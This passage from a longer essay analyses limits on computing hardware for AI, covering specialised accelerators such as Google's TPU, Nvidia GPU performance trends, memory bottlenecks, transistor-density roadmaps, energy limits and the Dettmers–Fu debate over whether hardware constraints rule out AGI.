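The 19% figure matters less to the argument than it seems to. Even perfect guessing would gain a factor of only about 1.2, plus the energy now spent undoing mistakes. A general-purpose processor loses more to the work it does around each piece of arithmetic, which a specialised chip can avoid.

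### Where a specialised chip saves energy

Mark Horowitz put numbers on this cost in his 2014 talk. His estimates, for 45-nanometre chips, are in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 32-bit integers | 3.1 |
| Read 64 bits from a 32-kilobyte cache | 20 |
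| Read 64 bits from a 1-megabyte cache | 100 |
| Read 64 bits from memory off the chip | 1,300–2,600 |
| Carry out a whole "add" instruction | about 70 |

Executing an ordinary add instruction uses about 700 times as much energy as the addition itself. The rest goes to fetching and decoding the instruction and moving data in and out of registers.

Hennessy and Patterson list four advantages of chips built for one class of work. The most important is a more efficient kind of parallelism. One instruction can drive hundreds or thousands of arithmetic units in lockstep, which spreads the 70 picojoules across all of them, and a compiler can plan the order of work in advance, so the chip doesn't have to predict it. The second is more efficient use of memory. A CPU's caches rely on predictions of which data a program will use again, but when the pattern is known, software can place data in small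 local memories and reuse it there. Third, a specialised chip can use shorter numbers. Neural networks often work well with 8-bit integers, and in Horowitz's table an 8-bit multiplication uses about a fifteenth of the energy of a 32-bit one. Finally, programmers write for these chips in specialised languages, such as TensorFlow for neural networks, which expose the parallelism and the memory pattern to the compiler.

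Their example was the first version of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which began running neural networks in the company's data centres in 2015. Its core is a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip can read each number once and use it many times. It performs 65,536 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, about 100 times what a single CPU core can sustain. Google had aimed for a tenfold improvement. On a weighted average of six neural networks from Google's own services, the TPU was 29 times faster than a CPU and more than 80 times as energy-efficient.

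Patterson worked at Google and helped write its 2017 paper on the TPU, which shows that the 80-fold figure leaves out the power used by the rest of the server. With the whole server included, the advantage was about 34-fold. The CPU was also mostly running the networks with 32-bit numbers. Google estimated that if 8-bit arithmetic sped up every network on the CPU as much as it had sped up the one it tried, the advantage without the server would fall to between 12 and 24 times. That is still a very large gain, and better transistors cannot explain it, because the TPU was made on an older manufacturing process than the CPU, 28 nanometres against 22.

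### The accelerator wall

Specialised chips may not keep improving quickly after a large first gain. In *The Accelerator Wall*, a 2019 paper from Princeton, Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued that much of these chips' later progress came from the transistors. They used data sheets for thousands of chips to model how much faster or more efficient a chip would become from better and more numerous transistors alone. They then divided the chip's total improvement by this amount to get the part that came from better design, which they called the specialisation return.

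Bitcoin mining was their most extreme case. Performance per unit area rose roughly 500-fold between the first dedicated mining chips and those at 16 nanometres. Better transistors accounted for a factor of about 300, leaving less than a factor of two for design improvements. According to a post on the blog of SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, mining repeats one fixed calculation, so there is little left to optimise after a good first design. Graphics offers more scope, but GPUs gained mainly by adding parallel units. Those need more transistors, and dark silicon limits them as it limits CPU cores.

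This is a good argument against expecting TPU-sized gains every few years, but it is weaker on how much credit specialisation deserves for past gains. CPU designers had the same improving transistors after 2015, yet by Hennessy and Patterson's measure CPU performance rose only 3% a year. Specialised chips are much better than general-purpose ones at turning twice as many transistors into twice as much useful work. Specialisation therefore helped designers benefit from Moore's law for longer, though they still depended on it.

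### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a very different division of credit in 2023. He estimated that the performance of a single Nvidia GPU at running neural networks had risen about a thousandfold in ten years, and split the gain into four factors:

16 (shorter numbers) × 12.5 (more complex instructions) × 2.5 (better manufacturing) × 2 (skipping zeros) = 1,000

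The first and last chips in Dally's comparison were the K20X of 2012 and the H100 of 2022. The number of transistors rose from 7.1 billion to 80 billion, a factor of 11, so Dally's 2.5 cannot be the whole contribution of manufacturing. Many of the extra transistors went into the units that carry out the complex instructions, and he counted their benefit under those instructions. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method would assign much more of the gain to transistors. The power limit also rose, from 235 to 700 watts, so performance per watt improved by a factor of only about 330.

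Whichever way one divides the past gain, most of Dally's factors will be hard to repeat:

- **Shorter numbers.** Nvidia went from 32 bits to 8 in this period and has since added 4-bit arithmetic. Only two more halvings remain before a number is a single bit, and accuracy may suffer well before that.
- **Complex instructions.** In Dally's figures, the energy spent on fetching and decoding an instruction fell from about 20 times that of the arithmetic to around a fifth of it. Removing the rest would save less than a fifth of the total.
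- **Skipping zeros.** Nvidia's hardware doubles its peak speed when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Networks with more zeros could gain more, but only if they still work well.
- **Manufacturing.** This can continue, but a factor of 2.5 per decade is less than 10% a year.

Nvidia's more recent claim of a thousandfold gain in eight years has the same weakness. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the claim compares 16-bit arithmetic on a 2016 chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a 2024 chip that skips zeros. Going from 16 bits to 4 usually gives a factor of 4, and skipping zeros gives another factor of 2. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, and the newer chip has two dies. The MIT team considers it implausible that number formats can keep getting shorter.

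### How the lecture's forecasts have fared

Accelerators have improved quickly even without shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Peak 16-bit performance grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, while 32-bit performance doubled every 1.67 years. For the best GPU of each year, 16-bit performance per watt rose 55% a year. The research group Epoch AI had found growth of only 36% a year in 16-bit performance, partly because it included many chips that were less widely used and analysed Nvidia's matrix units separately from its ordinary ones.

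These are theoretical peaks, and real programs often fall well short of them. GPUs made before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the team used their 32-bit speed instead. The 16-bit trend therefore includes a one-time gain from switching to shorter numbers. Dedicated matrix units brought another one-time jump in 2017.

I think their results for 64-bit arithmetic support the lecture most clearly. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI does not. The 64-bit performance of Nvidia's top GPUs has fallen since 2022, as the company has used the chip space for arithmetic on shorter numbers. Performance has improved rapidly for the work Nvidia now designs its chips to do, but users with other needs have not seen the same progress.

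For CPUs, 3% a year has turned out to be too low. On Geekbench 6, a common benchmark, Intel's best desktop chip of 2024 scores roughly two-thirds higher on a single core than its 2018 equivalent, a gain of about 9% a year. Apple's M5 of 2025 is more than twice as fast as that 2018 chip, a gain of about 12% a year. Hennessy and Patterson gave their lecture in the middle of Intel's manufacturing delay, when competition was also weak. Even so, both rates are far below the 52% a year of the 1990s, and the gap between CPUs and accelerators has widened much as they expected.

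There may be more room for improvement in general-purpose designs than they allowed. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on Frostbite, a CPU design with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core, or 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned it for. These results come from tests before manufacture and still have to be confirmed on a physical chip. The conventional core was also an in-order core, a simple type that gives up speed to save energy.

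Hennessy and Patterson also predicted a "Cambrian explosion" of new architectures. Enough appeared that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has kept a running survey of AI hardware since 2018 (Wahl, 2026, *Supercomputing researchers document evolution of AI hardware*). But Nvidia still sells over 90% of data-centre GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best GPU slightly surpassed Nvidia's in peak 16-bit performance in 2025, and attribute much of Nvidia's continued lead to its software.

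### Memory as the next limit

Arithmetic has improved so much faster than memory that it often no longer limits an AI chip's performance. In the MIT data, the rate at which a GPU can read its off-chip memory doubled only every 3.41 years. Patterson now treats memory's slower progress as the main problem. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes extra computing power as "relatively easy to deliver" and concentrates on memory and the connections between chips.

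The difficulty is worst when a language model writes its answer. It produces one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights, the numbers set in training. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes, so it must do about 300 operations on each byte to stay busy. For a single user, each 2-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte, which leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once with the same weights, but each conversation also needs its own stored data that can't be shared, so the problem returns when conversations are long.

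Adding more memory is not an easy remedy. Ma and Patterson found that the cost per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor, rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory fell to about half its 2022 price before shortages in 2026 raised all memory prices. The density of memory dies is also increasing more slowly. A fourfold increase used to take three to six years, but the one that began in 2014 will take more than ten. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that manufacturers have repeatedly been unable to make enough accelerators because they lacked the capacity to join HBM to processors.

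Two start-ups, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid off-chip memory by filling very large chips with SRAM. Language models soon became too big for these chips, and both companies had to add external memory. Later manufacturing nodes help this approach little because SRAM cells are barely shrinking. Ma and Patterson suggest stacking flash memory the way HBM stacks DRAM, which would hold about ten times as much data. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit a model's weights, which stay fixed during use, better than the data of a live conversation.

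They also propose placing processors directly under or over the memory, which brings back the heat problem of 3D stacking. To address this, they suggest dimming the processor, which only slightly slows work that is already limited by memory.

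## How much more practical compute engineers expect

Engineers could still increase usable computing power in four ways: denser transistors, less energy per operation, software that keeps chips busier, and more chips. Multiplying the estimated gains from all four would overstate the total, because the gains depend on each other. Denser transistors help little if the chip has too little power to run them, and a site with a fixed electricity supply can run more chips only if each one uses less.

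### Denser transistors

The most detailed public forecast of density comes from imec, which develops manufacturing methods with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and other companies. In May 2026 it updated its roadmap for logic chips, which now runs to 2041. Node names such as N2 and A14 no longer correspond to any physical dimension of the chip. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains two dimensions that engineers use instead. Gate pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring gates, and cell height is the height of a standard cell, the ready-made block from which designers assemble logic. Engineers multiply the two to get an area that tracks logic density. The table shows how this area changes over time, using the dates and dimensions in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

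| Node | Expected year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

Density rises 3.2-fold in 12 years, which is a doubling about every seven years. Moore's 1975 rate would give a factor of 64.

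Most of the gain comes from shorter cells. Cell height falls by a factor of 2.6, while gate pitch falls by a factor of only 1.2 and does not change between A10 and A5. To shorten the cells, imec is counting on stacking transistors. CMOS logic needs two kinds, n-type and p-type, which manufacturers now place side by side with a gap between them. In a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, one sits on top of the other, so the cell's height no longer has to include the gap, as imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs for adoption in the logic technology roadmap* explains. Intel's experiments with CFETs shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50 percent. Manufacturers must still find a way to connect and power the lower transistor, probably with wires underneath.

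These dates could easily slip. In imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, today's transistors last until A10, and the CFET is only a candidate for A7 in 2033. An earlier imec roadmap, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, put its arrival in 2028. Real chips also start out less dense than the roadmap. Intel's 18A process, which belongs to the N2 generation, has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and cells at least 160 nanometres tall, so its cells take up about a quarter more area than imec's figures for N2.

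The 3.2-fold gain is for a single layer of logic, but imec also plans to stack layers, an approach it calls CMOS 2.0. Only the densest logic would use the newest and most expensive process, with cache and power circuits on cheaper layers. A second layer of logic would double the gain for a given footprint, but the manufacturer would have to make both layers and the cooler would have to remove the heat from both. imec's memory plans may matter more for AI. It wants to turn the interposer, the slab of silicon that connects a processor to its memory, into a memory layer itself. The interposer's memory density would rise from 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 at A2, around 2041.

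### Less energy per operation

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing a bit must release a certain amount of heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much:

minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for one 16-bit operation, or 240 million times the limit. This ratio greatly overstates the room for improvement, partly because one operation involves many bits.

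A reliable switch needs more energy than Landauer's limit, because heat can push it over the energy barrier that holds its state, just as heat causes leakage. If the barrier is at Landauer's limit, the chance of such an error is one in two. With a barrier of 40 × kT, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors and 1.83-gigahertz clock would make roughly 600 errors a second if each transistor had one chance to fail per cycle. At 60 × kT, about 90 times Landauer's limit, it would make one error every nine days.

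Wires raise it further. Their capacitance, the charge they store per volt, is about 2 picofarads per centimetre and has hardly changed since 2007. Charging and discharging one micrometre of wire at 0.7 volts therefore uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or 34,000 times Landauer's limit. Smaller transistors help mainly because they sit closer together and need shorter wires.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, combined both costs in one formula:

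energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They estimated a range for each quantity in a chip built to do 4-bit arithmetic as efficiently as possible.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
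| Average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per centimetre) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The low figure of 30 switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The high figure allows for control circuits and a larger share of transistors switching. The researchers left out leakage after calculating that it would be small in most cases. They repeatedly drew random values from the ranges, and the results had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

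To compare this with the H100, they assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. The limit for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². The estimate's standard deviation is a factor of five, so a limit anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency would be unsurprising.

Chip makers will probably stop well short of this limit. The more optimistic results depend on a supply voltage far below today's, and supply voltage has only about halved in two decades. Gates also slow down as the voltage falls, so buyers would need more chips to do the same work. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. At these prices, few buyers would accept a much slower chip to save energy. The calculation also assumes the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out moving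 data the longer distance to and from memory, which often takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

Chips released since the H100 have achieved little of the 207-fold gain in efficiency. Blackwell Ultra performs about 1.8 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule by Nvidia's specifications, only a quarter more than the H100. In Epoch AI's chip data, Google's TPU v6e, from 2024, has 93% of the H100's computing power at 380 watts, so it is 1.7 times as efficient. That leaves a further gain of about 120-fold. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, a rate that Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs, chips would reach the full 207-fold gain about 21 years after the H100, in the early 2040s.

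AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, made a nearer-term forecast at a chip conference in February 2023 about a zettascale supercomputer, which would perform 10²¹ operations a second in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use. She said such a machine would need about 500 megawatts around 2035 if supercomputer efficiency kept doubling every 2.2 years. At the efficiency of Frontier, the leading supercomputer at the time, it would need about 19 gigawatts.

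Efficiency in 64-bit arithmetic has since fallen far behind her trend. The most efficient machine on the Green500 list of supercomputers performed 65 billion operations per joule in November 2022 and 73 billion three years later. That is a gain of 13%, compared with about 160% at her rate. AI companies still reached zettascale by using shorter numbers and more electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or about 3 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second at peak.

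Reversible computing could go below the floor that Ho and colleagues calculated. They left it out because chip makers would have to redesign their devices substantially to use it. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer discards information. A reversible circuit keeps enough of it to run each step backwards, and returns the energy stored on its gates and wires to the power supply instead of turning it into heat. To do this it must charge them gradually. If R is the resistance, C the capacitance and V the voltage, then charging over a time t much longer than R × C loses roughly:

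energy lost = (R × C ÷ t) × C × V²

A reversible circuit that takes ten times as long to switch loses a tenth as much energy. But a slower chip does less work per second, the extra circuits needed for reversibility take up space, and the transistors leak current the whole time. Researchers at MIT built small reversible processors in the 1990s, and in 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a chip that recovered part of the energy used in simple circuits. Nobody yet sells a reversible processor that competes with ordinary ones.

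### Better use of the hardware by software

Software can waste nearly all of a chip's capacity. Charles Leiserson of MIT and his colleagues demonstrated this in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020) by multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core Intel server. A simple Python program took about seven hours. The same program in C, a language closer to the hardware, ran 47 times faster. The group then spread the work over all the cores, divided the matrices into blocks that fit in the caches, and used instructions that process several numbers at once. The final version ran in 0.41 seconds, more than 62,000 times faster than the Python program.

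Even that version reached only about 40% of the processor's peak speed, so further tuning could have gained at most a factor of 2.5. AI developers start from roughly this point because, although their programs may be in Python, the heavy arithmetic runs in libraries that specialists have already tuned in the same ways. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) puts utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic speed that a program achieves, at about 20% in recent large training runs, which leaves at most a factor of 5 to gain. Meta reported around 40% when it trained Llama 3.1 in 2024, so doubling utilisation is a more realistic target.

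In inference, when a trained model answers users, utilisation is often below 10%. This suggests that a gain of more than tenfold is possible, but tuning the arithmetic helps little because the chip is mostly waiting for memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The extra factor of 1.8 came largely from newer chips, so software accounts for only part of it.

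Better algorithms provide a separate gain by reducing the number of operations a task needs. OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* argues that inefficiency inflates demand for GPUs about a millionfold and that AI laboratories are cutting the waste tenfold a year. Raising chip utilisation from 5% to 100% would give only a 20-fold gain, so nearly all of a millionfold saving would have to come from models that need far less computation. Chip engineering offers little basis for predicting how far that reduction can go.

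### More chips

The total supply of AI computing power has grown faster than the performance of individual chips. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

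Part of this growth comes from chips that deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. To reach 2.5-fold growth, buyers must also increase their spending by roughly 70% a year. Spending rose at close to that pace in the same data, from about $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Another ten years at that pace would bring annual spending to almost $50 trillion, around 40% of the world's current economic output. The growth must therefore slow within a decade unless AI makes the economy much larger or chips much cheaper.

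Finance may become a constraint sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, which would draw over 10 gigawatts before counting the power that servers and buildings need. That is about 670 watts per H100-equivalent, only slightly less than an H100 uses. The world has gained AI computing power mainly by making more chips and supplying them with more electricity.

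### Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025 two researchers who specialise in making AI run efficiently disagreed publicly about whether these hardware limits rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do whatever people can. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that they do. Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*.

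In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers argues that shrinking transistors helps arithmetic more than memory, because data still has to travel. He claims that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018 and have since improved only through one-time features, such as matrix units, faster memory and shorter numbers. He thinks these have run out now that chips use 4-bit arithmetic, and he expects improvements to whole racks of chips to end in 2026 or 2027. He also argues that steady progress in AI needs exponentially more resources, which better GPUs used to provide at roughly constant cost. Without further GPU improvements, he thinks scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

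The claim about 2018 is wrong if performance means peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, the data-centre version of Blackwell Ultra, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. The measure multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so splitting 16-bit arithmetic into twice as many 8-bit operations does not raise a chip's score. Some of the gain came before 2018 or from matrix units, which Dettmers would call a one-time feature. But the GB300 offers 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100, a 2020 chip that already had matrix units.

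Dettmers's claims about memory and energy are better supported. Memory speed has improved much more slowly than arithmetic, and Blackwell Ultra improved 16-bit efficiency by only a quarter over three years. The accelerator wall argument also supports his view that designers run out of one-time improvements.

Dettmers's forecast about scaling has done badly so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for leading language models was growing fivefold a year. Its 2025 study *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributed such growth mainly to larger machines, which don't depend on each chip getting much better. Dettmers also suggested that AI progress might be plateauing. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The two years in his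 forecast run until the end of 2027, and the spending figures support his case better over a decade than over that period.

Fu replies, in Together AI's summary, that utilisation is low and that new models lag behind new hardware. He argues that matching software better to chips and training in 4-bit could provide the next tenfold gain. Doubling utilisation from 20% to 40% is plausible, but it would equal only about five months of growth in training compute at the recent rate. The rest of the tenfold gain would have to come mostly from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers can adopt only once. Fu is right that the hardware can deliver more, but the possible gain is small compared with what the industry has gained by buying more chips.

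The delay between building new hardware and releasing models trained on it is a better argument. Fu pointed out in 2025 that existing models had been trained on older chips and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to contribute. The largest data centre now has 15 times the computing power that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 1, the largest in September 2024. Models trained at the largest new sites will keep arriving for some time even if chips stop improving.

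Neither set of figures settles whether AGI is possible. Dettmers does not estimate how much computation AGI requires, which he would need to do to show that hardware rules it out. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, and his case against robots rests mainly on the cost of collecting training data. Fu can show that more computation is available, but not that it will be enough. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the two still disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI agents were already useful for demanding work, which for Fu included writing the low-level code that runs on GPUs.
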